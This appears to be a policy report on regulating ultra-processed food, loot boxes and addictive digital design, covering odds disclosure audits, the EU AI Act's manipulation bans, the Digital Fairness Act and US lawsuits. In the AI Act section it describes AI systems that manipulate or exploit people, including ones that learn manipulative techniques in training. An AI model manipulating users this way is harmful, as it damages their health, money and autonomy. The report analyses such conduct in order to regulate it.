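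In 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Agriculture began work on a uniform federal definition of ultra-processed food by asking the public for evidence. A single definition would spare companies from meeting different state rules. But companies would all be designing products to the same definition, so a loophole in it would affect food nationwide.

### The cost to poorer households

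An American case about food aid also depended on a definition. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps nearly 39 million Americans buy groceries. The federal government had allowed 23 states to stop people from using it to buy soft drinks and, in some states, sweets. In June 2026, federal judge Amy Berman Jackson ruled against these restrictions, as ABC7 Los Angeles' *Judge rules government can't stop SNAP dollars from buying candy* (2026) reports. Congress had defined the food SNAP covers as any food for home consumption except alcohol, tobacco and hot meals, and Jackson ruled that the government could not approve narrower definitions to improve nutrition. She said she was not judging whether the restrictions were a good idea.

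Colorado had already dropped its plan after a hearing in March. SNAP recipients said they would face stigma at the checkout if they picked a banned item by mistake. The rules were also confusing, since they allowed drinks with at least 50% juice but not those with less. Unlike a levy or a warning label, such a ban applies only to people on low incomes. It also gives manufacturers less reason to change a recipe, because everyone else can still buy the product.

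Sugar taxes also fall more heavily on poorer households, which spend a larger share of their income on food and drink. Luick and colleagues found that the price of drinks in the top tax tier rose by about 49p per litre when Britain's levy began, twice the tax. A family that kept buying two litres a week would pay about £51 more a year. It could avoid this by switching to a drink with less than 5 g of sugar per 100 ml, since those drinks had no lasting price increase.

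Warning labels do not have to raise prices. Paraje and colleagues cite a study which found that the prices of labelled products in Chile did not change relative to others. Taillie and colleagues report that poorer Chilean households cut the calories they bought by about as much as richer ones did.

The benefits for weight look less equal. Paraje and colleagues found no significant effect among children whose mothers had not finished high school. In this group, the estimate for girls with 18 months under the law ruled out the average benefit, while the estimate for boys was too imprecise to do so. Poorer children may therefore need help beyond labels, such as better school meals. When Britain announced its levy, the government promised to spend the revenue on school sport and breakfasts, according to *The Untapped Power of Soda Taxes*.

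## Loot box bans and odds disclosure

Governments have mainly responded to loot boxes by banning them or making companies publish the odds. Belgium's ban failed because nobody enforced it. Most of the top games in China and South Korea publish odds, though often where players are unlikely to look. There is also little evidence that people who know the odds spend less.

### How a loot box works

A player pays real money, often by first buying a virtual currency, to open a loot box, such as a chest or card pack. The game then draws a reward at random, such as a new outfit or a more powerful character. Xiao and Park (2025), in *Better than industry self-regulation*, found loot boxes in 90 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in South Korea.

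Loot boxes resemble gambling because players stake money on an uncertain result and usually fail to get what they wanted. The rewards also arrive on the kind of random schedule that sustains gambling. The main difference is that players can rarely turn a prize into cash, so most countries do not regulate loot boxes as gambling.

If each box has a chance $p$ of containing the item a player wants, the chance of still lacking it after $n$ boxes is

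$$(1-p)^n$$

If an item has a 1% chance of appearing in each box, players need to buy 100 boxes on average to get it, which costs £250 at £2.50 per box. But $0.99^{100}$ is about 0.37, so 37% of people who buy 100 boxes still lack the item. About 5% still lack it after 300 boxes, having spent £750, and their next box still has a 1% chance. *What are the odds?*, an audit of British games, mentions a reward with a 1 in 125,000 chance from a £2.50 box, which would cost £312,500 on average.

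Many games limit bad luck with a "pity" rule, which guarantees an item after a set number of purchases. If each box has a 1% chance of containing the item, guaranteeing it by the 100th box lowers the average number needed from 100 to 63. The rule also gives players a reason to continue. Someone who has opened 80 boxes without getting the item needs only about 18 more on average, so stopping feels like wasting the money already spent.

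### What the audits found

Leon Xiao, a researcher at City University of Hong Kong, has led audits of loot box rules in several countries. Belgium's are the strictest. In 2018 its Gaming Commission decided that loot boxes were already illegal under the country's broad gambling law, and it threatened to prosecute companies that kept selling them. *Breaking Ban*, Xiao's study of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium in mid-2022, found that 82 still sold loot boxes. Xiao (2023) reports in *The Belgian ‘ban’ on loot boxes did NOT work* that Belgium's justice minister accepted the result when journalists asked him about it.

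Elsewhere, the audits looked at whether games disclosed their odds. Xiao and his colleagues used much the same method each time, so Xiao and Park could compare the results. The audits sampled top-earning iPhone games, and the percentages cover only those with loot boxes.

| Country and date of audit | Source of the rule | Games disclosing odds | Prominence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China, 2020 | Law since 2017 | 95.6% | Many disclosures hard to find |
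| South Korea, 2024 | Law since March 2024 | 84.4% | 34.4% of games disclosed prominently |
| Britain, 2021 | Industry rules | 64.0% | Some disclosures hard to find |
| Netherlands, 2024 | General consumer law | 34.9% | Some disclosures hard to find |

The Dutch figure is low partly because about a quarter of the games in that sample were casino simulations, which rarely disclosed odds. Without them, the figure rises to 48.4%, compared with 85.1% in South Korea.

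In the Korean audit, researchers played each game for up to an hour, stopped at the first loot box they found and looked for odds on the purchase screen. They counted a disclosure as prominent if it appeared automatically or behind a button that mentioned probabilities. Only two games showed the odds automatically. The most common method was a small generic symbol, such as a question mark. One football game's probability button led to an error page, and another game sent players to an online forum that required identity verification.

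These figures probably overstate compliance. More detailed studies in China and Britain found that games often disclosed the odds for their most obvious loot box but not for others that players encountered later. But the Korean audit started on the day the law took effect, so compliance there may have improved since.

Disclosures can also omit the odds of getting the specific item a player wants. Suppose a game publishes a 1% chance of a "legendary" reward and there are ten equally likely legendary characters. A player who wants a particular one has a 0.1% chance per box and needs 1,000 boxes on average. South Korea therefore requires odds for each item, but only 60% of the games with loot boxes provided them.

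### Why enforcement failed

Belgium's regulator lacked the resources to police thousands of games, most of them from abroad. *Heavy spenders in digital games* puts the maximum fine at €800,000, but companies had little reason to fear it as long as nobody imposed it. App stores might have been easier to police than individual developers. In 2025, a Belgian court referred a case against Apple to the European Union's highest court. The parties soon settled, according to *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media*.

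In Britain, the problem was that no authority was responsible for checking disclosures. Apple requires games in its store to disclose loot box odds, as *Beneath the label* explains, but a third of the British games with loot boxes disclosed none. Apple could remove these games, but it earns a commission on in-game purchases.

South Korea has tried much harder to enforce odds disclosure. In the law's first 100 days, its games regulator reviewed 1,255 cases and asked for 266 corrections, of which companies made 185. The government then issued formal orders in five of the outstanding cases, all involving foreign companies, and none had complied when the regulator reported. The maximum fine for ignoring an order is about $14,500. A game earning $1 million a day would make that back in 21 minutes. The regulator planned to ask Apple and Google to remove games that kept refusing. Removal is a stronger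 threat, but players would also lose the items they had paid for.

Disclosed odds can also be false. In January 2024, South Korea's Fair Trade Commission fined the games company Nexon about $8.9 million for deliberately publishing incorrect odds in *MapleStory*. Investigators had access to internal company documents, which players and academic auditors lack.

Xiao and Park conclude that an actively enforced law works better than industry rules. The Korean results support this, although the countries differ in other ways and were audited in different years. Belgium's unenforced ban had less effect than Britain's voluntary rules, which shows that active enforcement is essential.

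### Does knowing the odds change spending?

No government tested odds disclosure before requiring it. The best evidence Xiao and Park cite on its effects is a survey of Chinese players who had seen disclosed odds. Most said their spending had not changed, about 20% said they spent less, and about 10% said they spent more.

Even the direction of the overall effect is uncertain. If everyone had spent the same amount before, and the first group cut its spending by a fifth while the second raised it by half, total spending would have risen by 1%. Self-reports are also unreliable because people may not remember what they spent or know why it changed.

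Disclosure could fail because players misunderstand the numbers. Many people would read a 1% chance as a promise of the item within 100 boxes. Xiao and Park found no published research on whether players understand disclosed odds, and children may find them especially difficult. A studio could cheaply A/B test prominent odds and test whether showing the likely cost in pounds works better than a percentage.

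Disclosure may still be worth requiring, because people are entitled to know what they are buying and published odds give regulators a specific claim to check. But there is no good evidence so far that disclosure protects people who have trouble stopping.

### The link with problem gambling

People who spend more on loot boxes tend to report more severe gambling problems. Studies in many countries have found this correlation, and two meta-analyses of earlier studies have confirmed it. *Opening Pandora's Loot Box* found only weak links in China, so the strength of the correlation may vary between cultures.

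Most of this evidence is correlational and cannot show that loot boxes cause gambling problems. People who already have gambling problems may be drawn to loot boxes, or a trait such as impulsivity may lead to both. Newer studies that followed young people over time provide somewhat better evidence. Those who bought loot boxes were more likely to gamble six months later, and spent more when they did. These studies show that the loot box purchases came first, but an impulsive teenager might start buying loot boxes at 15 and betting at 16 without one causing the other.

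Some policies depend more than others on the direction of causation. If loot boxes create new gamblers, keeping children away from them should reduce gambling later. If they only attract people who already have gambling problems, banning them for children would do little to reduce gambling, but people who struggle to stop could still spend a lot of money on them.

### New rules for minors

Brazil has adopted one of the broadest restrictions. Its Digital Statute for Children and Adolescents (Ministry of Human Rights and Citizenship, 2025) bans loot boxes in games aimed at minors or likely to be used by them. The law took effect on 17 March 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Enforcement of Brazil’s ECA Digital introduces new obligations for companies* (2026). Companies offering anything unsuitable for under-18s must verify users' ages and cannot just ask them how old they are. Penalties include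 fines of up to 10% of a corporate group's Brazilian revenue, capped at R$50 million per violation, and suspension of the service.

The law defines a loot box as a paid purchase whose contents the player does not know in advance, which may leave a loophole. A game could show what is in one box before the player pays, but reveal what is in the next only after the player has bought the first. Players would know the contents of every box they bought, but would still be paying for another chance at the item they wanted.

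Enforcement is just beginning. In October 2026 Brazil's Justice Ministry asked the country's data protection agency to investigate loot boxes in six games (Grandi, 2026, *Governo pede fiscalização de seis jogos eletrônicos por semelhança com bets*). The games are *Call of Duty*, *Counter-Strike 2*, *Genshin Impact*, *NBA 2K26*, *PUBG Mobile* and *WWE 2K26* (DOL, 2026, *Call of Duty, NBA 2K e mais*). *Os jogos na mira do governo por sistema de recompensas* (Souza, 2026) reports that the ministry chose them because they had not introduced age checks.

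The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had already brought a case over *Genshin Impact*. In January 2025 the game's maker, which trades as HoYoverse, agreed to pay $20 million to settle allegations that it had collected children's data without parental consent and misled players about the odds and cost of rare "five-star" characters. Players had to convert dollars into one virtual currency and then exchange that for another, at awkward rates that hid the price, before they could open a box. Suppose $20 buys 1,300 gems and a box costs 160. Each box then costs about $2.46, which few players would work out, and after eight boxes they have 20 gems left that are useless unless they buy more.

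Under the settlement, HoYoverse must get a parent's consent before anyone under 16 buys a loot box, disclose odds and exchange rates, and let players pay directly in real money. Claims Journal's *Video Game Maker Paying $20 Million in FTC Kid-Privacy Case* (2025) reports that the company did not admit wrongdoing and called many of the allegations inaccurate. The terms bind only HoYoverse, so other American games can keep using layered currencies unless the FTC pursues them too.

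Britain still relies on the industry to protect players from the risks of loot boxes. *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (DCMS, 2026) reports a survey in which 45% of children had spent money on loot boxes and a third of parents lacked even a basic understanding of them. In December 2026 the government set out a four-point plan covering age checks, awareness of risks, clearer information and monitoring. According to *UK Loot Box Plan* (Tupikova, 2026), the industry's own plan is due in late January 2027, and the government will consider legislation if progress is slow. *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026) reports that the European Commission has gone further, proposing to bar games from selling loot boxes to under-18s.

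### When odds and prices differ by player

Disclosure rules are largely written as if every player were offered the same box at the same price. Pity rules already give players different odds, since one player's next box may have a 1% chance of containing a rare item while another's is guaranteed to contain one. Studios also personalize offers, and they could in principle use software to personalize the odds. The audits provide no evidence that any studio does this, but they could not have detected it, because they recorded what each game disclosed without testing whether odds differed between accounts.

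Suppose a game publishes odds of 1%, which is the average across all its boxes, and a price of £2.50. These invented players could all see the same disclosure:

| Player | Actual odds | Price per box | Average cost of the item | Chance of lacking it after 100 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard terms | 1% | £2.50 | £250 | 37% |
| Discount | 1% | £1.50 | £150 | 37% |
| Reduced odds | 0.5% | £2.50 | £500 | 61% |

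The third player would have trouble proving anything. To distinguish odds of 0.5% from 1% with reasonable confidence, a player would have to open about 2,000 boxes on one account, which would cost £5,000. Almost half of the complaints that South Korea's regulator received in the law's first 100 days alleged manipulated odds. Some of these complaints may be justified, but even when the odds really are 1%, many unlucky players will be convinced that they were cheated.

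A studio can raise spending without changing the odds, so the published 1% would remain accurate. A model could offer a discount just after a player loses a match, or feature the one character missing from that player's collection. The studio could also make levels harder so that a powerful character becomes more useful.

Players would need to see their own current odds for each item, how close they are to any guarantee, and how much they are likely to spend in real money. For the standard box without a pity rule, the purchase screen could show that a 50% chance of getting the item costs about £173 and a 95% chance about £748. It should also show whether the game used the player's data to choose the odds, price or timing of the offer.

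Players cannot check most of this themselves, so regulators would also need the range of odds and prices across all players, the data behind them, and the objective of the system that selects offers. A simpler rule would require the same odds and pity terms for everyone and allow only prices to vary. Published odds would then apply equally to every player again, and studios would lose little legitimate flexibility because they could still offer discounts.

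## European Union rules on manipulative AI and addictive design

The European Union has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. The ban applies only where significant harm occurs or is reasonably likely, and few AI-optimized foods, games or betting offers would clearly meet that test. In November 2026 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would regulate addictive design directly. It would let adults switch off features that encourage compulsive use and ban the sale of loot boxes to children in games.

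Two of the four main measures are law. The other two are proposals that the European Parliament and the Council, where member governments vote, can still change.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Law, applied since February 2025 | AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerability and causes significant harm |
| Digital Services Act | Law | Online platforms, with the strictest duties for the largest |
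| KIDS Act | Proposed in September 2026 | Children's safety online, including addictive design |
| Digital Fairness Act | Proposed on 11 November 2026 | Business practices towards consumers, with new rules for digital ones |

### The bans in the AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and its Article 5 lists the uses it forbids outright. One of them is manipulation. A system breaks this ban only if it meets all three conditions:

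- It uses a subliminal technique, which works below the level of awareness, or a purposefully manipulative or deceptive one.
- The technique materially distorts people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision and leading them to one they would not otherwise have made.
- The result is significant harm to them or to someone else, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

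A separate ban covers AI that exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also applies only where there is distorted behaviour and significant harm, but the technique does not have to be hidden or deceptive. An offer that is open about its terms could therefore break the ban.

Under both bans, the distortion can be the system's objective or only its effect, and the company need not intend any harm. A studio that told a system only to raise playing time could be responsible for any manipulative techniques the system found. In its February 2025 guidelines on Article 5, the Commission accepts that a system can learn such techniques in training without anyone planning them. The guidelines do not bind courts, but national authorities will probably follow them.

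They define harm broadly, to include damage to physical health, mental health and finances, including small harms that add up over time. But they exclude ordinary persuasion, and the AI Act's preamble protects common advertising practices that are otherwise legal.

### Applying the bans to a snack, a game and a bonus

An AI-formulated snack would almost certainly fall outside Article 5, which covers AI systems that manipulate or exploit people, because the AI proposes a recipe but the shopper deals only with the food. The closest equivalent to a subliminal technique would be a softer texture that makes people eat faster without noticing. Even then, the texture rather than the AI system would be affecting them, and they would still know what they had bought. An AI system that wrote deceptive advertisements for the snack would be easier to bring under the ban.

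Electronic Arts' hidden difficulty adjustment comes closer, because a player who lost could not tell that the system had picked a hard board. A regulator could call that manipulative and argue that some players would have stopped if they had known. But total playing time rose by at most 9% in the company's tests, which is far from significant harm for most players. The regulator would need evidence that the adjustment caused particular players to lose sleep or miss work or school.

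The case is stronger when the players are children. The guidelines' examples of prohibited AI include a game that studies each child's behaviour and creates personalized, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. The harms listed include lost sleep and poor results at school. This harm is assumed in the example, but a regulator would have to demonstrate it for a real game. Gaming disorder affects only a small minority of players, but Article 5 protects individuals as well as groups, so harm to a minority could be enough.

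The ban on exploiting vulnerability fits targeted betting bonuses better than the ban on subliminal techniques, because customers can read the offer, even if they cannot see why they got it. The guidelines give the example of an algorithm that aims advertisements for predatory loans at people in poor areas who are desperate for money. A betting company that used a model to send bonuses to people in debt would be doing much the same thing.

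Gambling disorder is not on Article 5's list of vulnerabilities. A severe case might count as a disability, which EU law defines to include long-term mental impairments, but a company could dispute that. The company could also argue that its uplift model selected people by how they respond to bonuses, not by whether they have a disorder. The words "objective or effect" apply to the distortion of behaviour, so a regulator would still have to show that the system exploits the vulnerability.

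Harm would be easier to prove for the bonus than for the game because betting companies record every loss. But Customer B in the earlier example lost only an extra $2 in a week after counting the bonus, so a regulator would have to add up the losses from many offers or find customers who lost much more.

Companies that break either ban risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities have had the power to impose these fines since August 2025, but no penalty for manipulation or exploitation appears to be public. Many governments were late to name the enforcement authorities. Regulators can also use other laws that require less proof.

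### TikTok and the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to mental health. The Commission can therefore act against a company for neglecting a risk, without having to show that a particular feature seriously harmed a particular person.

In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke this law. It objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations. It also found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spent on the app at night. TikTok offered tools to limit screen time, but the Commission thought users could dismiss them too easily. It suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scrolling, introduce effective breaks and change how it recommends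 videos.

TikTok rejected the findings. They are preliminary, so the company can respond before the Commission decides whether it broke the law. A final decision against TikTok could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission is looking at the same design question in a case about Snapchat, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Digital Fairness Act*.

An earlier case, over the TikTok Lite app, went faster. In 2024 the app gave people points for watching videos and liking posts, and they could exchange the points for rewards such as vouchers. The Commission opened proceedings in April, and by August TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw the scheme from the EU and not bring it back. The company could remove this separate programme without rebuilding its main product, whereas infinite scrolling and recommendations are central to how TikTok works.

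This law covers few of the products in the betting and gaming cases because it is written for platforms that publish users' posts, which a typical puzzle game or online casino does not do. *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, from the Brussels think tank EPC, reports that Apple, Google and TikTok nonetheless told the Commission that existing EU rules already addressed the harms. They have a point about TikTok, which this law covers, but not about casino apps.

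### How the proposals define addictive design

The Digital Fairness Act would fill that gap by covering any business that sells to EU consumers, wherever it is based. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 with a regulation, which applies directly in all 27 member states. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the directive predates the "data and attention economy" and in-app purchases.

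The proposed Digital Fairness Act and KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the articles that create rights and duties (Fernandes and Palumbo, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, 2026). The two proposals are meant to work together. The Digital Fairness Act sets stricter rules for children but largely leaves age checks to the KIDS Act, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's article-by-article review, *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

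The Digital Fairness Act defines addictive features as those that a company designed to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or could reasonably foresee would do so. Article 17 covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks (rewards for returning daily), notifications that the user did nothing to trigger, and some interactions with AI. The Commission could add more features later.

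The foreseeability test resembles those in Britain's slot machine rules and the Massachusetts regulation on bettors' data. A company's own A/B tests could become evidence of what it should have foreseen.

Article 3 would also count a consumer's continued use of a service as a "transactional decision". In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, the consumer law scholars Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) describe this as a clarification of how the existing directive has come to be interpreted. A free game could therefore treat a player unfairly by keeping them playing, even if it never sold them anything.

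The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, rejects the category of addictive design. ITIF (2026) says that the Commission could not cite clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that social media addiction is not a recognized disorder. It also says that "compulsive" or "excessive" use could describe books and television.

The criticism of "excessive" is fair, because someone has to decide how much is too much, and a service with a devoted audience could fall under the term. "Compulsive" is easier to test, since researchers can ask people whether they have tried to stop and failed. The lack of a diagnosis is a weaker objection for games and gambling than for social media, because gaming disorder and gambling disorder are both official diagnoses. A consumer law can also reasonably restrict a feature that makes people lose sleep or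 money without waiting for doctors to call it an addiction.

### The off switch

For adults, the main remedy is a setting that turns addictive features off. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn these features off by default but rejected that option, partly to avoid disrupting business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that this leaves people to protect themselves from features that companies deliberately design and test. She is a policy adviser at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups. In *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), EDRi had asked for features that encourage people to spend time or money to be off by default.

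The Australian trial of betting messages shows how much the default could matter. People who opted out spent 39% less than those who kept receiving messages. If the effect were the same for everyone and 10% of customers turned the messages off, total spending would fall by 3.9%. Under the same assumption, if the messages were off by default and half the customers turned them on, spending would fall by 19.5%. The gap would be wider if the heaviest gamblers were the least likely to look for the off switch.

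If streaks were off by default, people who like them would have to turn them on, which seems a small burden if it takes one tap. Domínguez de Olazábal cites the Commission's public consultation, in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to opt in to such features. The figure excludes everyone who opposed action, and people who answer consultations tend to have strong views, so it is weak evidence of what the public wants.

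She also expects the off switch, like cookie banners, to have confusing settings that frustrate people until someone proposes weakening the law. The proposal offers some protection against this by blacklisting ten deceptive design practices, such as making refusal deliberately complicated and repeatedly pressing people to reverse a decision. Article 29 would also ban interface designs that undermine the new digital rules. A game that asked players every morning to restore their streaks would risk breaching both the blacklist and Article 29.

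Her legal worry is harder to answer. The proposal bans manipulative interfaces in general, and some addictive features might break that ban even if users can turn them off. Companies could argue that being able to turn a feature off makes it acceptable. Lawmakers could settle this by stating in the law that an off switch is not a defence.

Off switches have a more basic limit in games. People can turn off notifications because they know they are getting them, but they would not know to look for a switch that stopped a game from choosing harder boards or uneven opponents. A studio might also deny that it had to provide one. The definition could cover such a system if the studio could foresee compulsive play, but a regulator would first have to find out that the system existed.

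### Loot boxes, game currencies and children

The strictest rules are for games. They would apply when a game is directed at minors, or when the company knows "with reasonable certainty" that a player is under 18. In those cases, the game could not sell loot boxes or other paid random rewards, advantages over other players, or ways to progress faster. Paid virtual currencies would stay off unless a parent approved them.

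The ban on paying to progress could affect business models more than the loot box ban would. In the puzzle game that Ascarza and colleagues studied, for example, players could pay to skip the wait at each gate. Selling that skip to children would probably be illegal under the proposal. The ban would also remove one reason for studios to make levels frustrating, at least for players they know to be young.

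Under the proposed EU Digital Fairness Act, adults could still buy loot boxes, but games would have to disclose the odds and let players turn loot boxes off entirely. The proposal would also introduce spending limits, according to *EU Digital Fairness Act would tighten rules on loot boxes* (Evans, 2026). Petrov reports that games would have to disclose the odds for each type of item. If "type" can mean a rarity level, games could still omit the odds of getting a specific item, which South Korea requires them to disclose.

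Games would have to show prices in real money as well. Where an item has no direct price, the calculation would ignore bulk bonuses. For example, if 1,000 coins normally cost €10 and a €100 bundle contains 12,000, a 1,000-coin sword would have to show a price of €10, even though coins in the bundle cost €8.33 per thousand.

Much depends on which games count as directed at minors. The proposal allows age ratings to serve as evidence, including those of PEGI, the European rating system. The industry reads this as covering every game rated below 18. Since June 2026, PEGI has given a rating of at least 16 to games that sell paid random items, known as loot boxes. Petrov notes that a game rated 16 for selling loot boxes might then have to remove them because of that rating. Studios that wanted to keep them would need an 18 rating, and would still have to refuse any customer they knew to be under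 18.

The trade bodies Video Games Europe and the European Games Developer Federation called the proposal "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate". They said it would mean fewer games for European players and undermine protections that already work, including age ratings and parental controls, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026). The German games association objected that the bans are the same for 6-year-olds and 17-year-olds.

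The German objection is the strongest of these. A 17-year-old can understand a loot box better than a 6-year-old can, and a graduated rule could allow small purchases with a parent's consent. The claim about existing protections is weaker, given how many British games ignored the industry's own rules on disclosing odds. But an EU ban would not help much if nobody enforced it, as happened in Belgium.

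### Personalized offers and gambling

The rules on personalization are narrower. Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling if the company knows with reasonable certainty that the person is a minor, or if it uses sensitive data such as information about health. Article 13 would ban personalized prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, if the company knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable.

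Companies would not have to collect extra data to find out who is vulnerable. This protects privacy, but it also gives companies a reason to avoid finding out. A European company that chose not to predict gambling problems, as former employees say DraftKings did, could argue that it had no reasonable certainty about any customer.

Regulators might also be able to use the rules on sensitive data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can count as sensitive if they indirectly reveal sensitive information. If late-night deposits and growing bets reveal a gambling disorder, a regulator could argue that a model using them relies on health data. The company would reply that it predicted only how customers would respond to a bonus. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalized advertising that exploits vulnerability, which would have avoided this dispute,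 but Article 12 does not include it.

The proposal also changes who counts as vulnerable. The 2005 directive refers to infirmity, age or credulity. The new test adds a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from a person's circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks the threshold is too high, because exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how people respond to commercial pressure. The recovering addict who sued Sky Betting and Gaming would probably have met the test, but someone who bets more than usual after a bad day at work probably would not, even though a model trained on betting records could respond to both.

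The proposal does not exclude gambling, and European Lotteries, an association of lottery operators, wants lawmakers to add an exclusion, according to Tupikova (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act Covers Gambling, European Lotteries Object*. Online casinos would presumably have to let users turn off unprompted notifications and streaks. Their slot machines would probably fall outside the loot box rules, which cover virtual items with random rewards, not cash prizes. Influencers could not promote gambling where the law already bans advertising it.

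Excluding gambling would be hard to justify on grounds of harm, because there is stronger evidence that marketing increases spending on betting than on most games. Operators could reasonably ask lawmakers to prevent conflicts with national licensing rules, but a narrow exception would be enough for that.

### Penalties, timing and expected benefits

Breaking any of the new digital rules would automatically count as an unfair practice. In the largest cross-border cases, the Commission could investigate companies itself and fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In cases that national authorities pursue together, the maximum fine would be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. If a company had an annual turnover of €6 billion worldwide, including €300 million in those countries, the Commission could fine it up to €360 million, while the maximum fine in a joint national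 case would have to be at least €12 million.

According to Benton (2026), in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*, the Commission's new powers depend on a separate reform of consumer law enforcement, which lawmakers would also have to pass. The Digital Fairness Act would apply 12 months after it entered into force, a period that EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers short for a law that requires so many companies to redesign their interfaces. The EU's separate Product Liability Directive covers claims for compensation over defective products, including software.

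In its impact assessment, the Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers each year. The total includes a monetary value for the time people lose. It comes to roughly €30 a year for each of the EU's about 450 million people, which would be equivalent to three hours of lost time at an assumed value of €10 an hour.

The estimate covers the whole package, from subscription traps to loot boxes, so it does not measure the harm from addictive design alone. Lost time is also difficult to value. Only the hours of autoplay that people regret are a loss, and a company's records do not distinguish them from the hours people enjoy. That part of the estimate also rises in proportion to the value assigned to an hour. The figure is therefore better evidence that the Commission expects sizeable benefits than of how large they will be.

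### Why food is largely untouched

Sibony and colleagues call the Digital Fairness Act's title a misnomer, because the proposal would carry over the EU's general ban on unfair practices both online and offline, including in shops. A biscuit maker could not lie about sugar on a packet or in an advertisement. But this kind of consumer law regulates how companies promote, sell and supply products, and making a biscuit softer or fattier does not mislead anyone about it.

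The new rules on addictive design apply even less to food, because they deal with scrolling, streaks and notifications. Continuing to use a service would count as a decision, but taking another biscuit from a packet would not, since the purchase is already over. The rules would cover a food delivery app, so a customer could turn off its streaks and prompts to order dinner, but they would not affect the recipes.

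The Commission could not easily extend the rules to food later, because it could add only digital practices to the blacklist without a new law. Sibony and colleagues want that power to cover the whole list, so that the Commission can also respond to new unfair practices in shops. Even then, the power would help only against misleading or aggressive selling.

EU food law deals mainly with safety, labelling and health claims, and has no test for whether a recipe makes people overeat. A manufacturer could use AI to search for the recipe that people eat most of and probably still comply with the law, provided the ingredients were legal and the label accurate. To restrict such a recipe, the EU would need a rule about the food itself, such as a limit on energy density or a tax, but the evidence on which properties cause overeating is still incomplete.

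## Lawsuits over addictive design

In 2026 a federal court permanently dismissed a man's claim that ultra-processed food had made him ill. The same year, a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google to pay $6 million to a woman who had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively as a child. Plaintiffs can more easily prove that a product harmed them when the company has recorded their use of it, as game and betting companies do and food companies mostly do not. A new EU directive will also make it easier to sue over software that harms people's mental health.

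### What plaintiffs have to prove

American plaintiffs mostly rely on four kinds of claim. The details vary between states, but these are the main elements:

| Claim | What the plaintiff must show |
|---|---|
| Design defect | The design made the product unreasonably dangerous, usually because a safer design was practical, and this caused the harm |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a danger that users would not recognize, did not warn them adequately, and this caused the harm |
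| Negligence | The company did not take reasonable care, and this caused the harm |
| Public nuisance | The company unreasonably interfered with something the public shares, such as public health |

A plaintiff could sue the studio behind a phone game that sends children notifications at 2 a.m. for design defect, negligence or failure to warn. To prove a design defect, the plaintiff could argue that a version without nighttime notifications would be much safer and almost as good. In many states the studio would then be liable even if it had been careful. But design defect claims require a product, and American courts have disagreed about whether an app is one. To prove negligence, the plaintiff would have to show that a careful studio would not have sent the notifications. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff would argue that the studio should have told parents about the risk.

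Courts usually distinguish general causation, whether the product can cause this kind of harm, from specific causation, whether it harmed this particular person. Governments usually bring public nuisance claims on behalf of a community, so they can mostly avoid proving specific causation. They can rely on population statistics without showing which product made which resident ill.

### Two food cases

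In December 2024 a man named Martinez, who has type 2 diabetes and fatty liver disease, sued Kraft Heinz, PepsiCo and other food companies for failing to warn people about the risks of ultra-processed food. A judge dismissed his first complaint in 2025 as "woefully deficient". He added more detail about what he had eaten, but in summer 2026 the court dismissed the case again and barred him from amending it further. Zimmerman (2026), in *Food giants defeat lawsuit calling ultraprocessed products addictive*, reports that Martinez could not tie his illnesses to the companies' products. The court also ruled that a correlation between the rise of these foods and that of childhood disease did not show that the foods caused the disease.

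Better population statistics might not have saved his case. Suppose that people who eat a lot of a food get a disease at $R$ times the rate of other people, and that the food causes the whole difference. The share of the heavy eaters' cases that the food caused is

$$\frac{R-1}{R}$$

Plaintiffs in civil court must show that a product more likely than not caused their harm, so a case that rests on statistics alone needs an $R$ above 2. The long-term studies of ultra-processed food described earlier linked it to a rise of at most 62% in the risk of death. Even if the food caused all of that increase, it would account for only 38% of the deaths among the heaviest eaters. The figures for diabetes may differ, and a plaintiff can add personal evidence, such as having no family history of the disease, but would still have to divide the blame among dozens of brands.

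The same 38% would be strong evidence in a city's lawsuit, because if 1,000 heavy eaters fell ill, the food would have caused about 380 of the cases, even though nobody could say which ones. San Francisco is using this kind of approach in a public nuisance suit against Kraft Heinz, Coca-Cola, General Mills and other companies. The case remains in state court, but a judge refused to make the companies repay the $83,000 that the city and its private lawyers spent keeping it there (O’Brien (2026), in *Judge denies San Francisco’s $83K request in UPF suit*).

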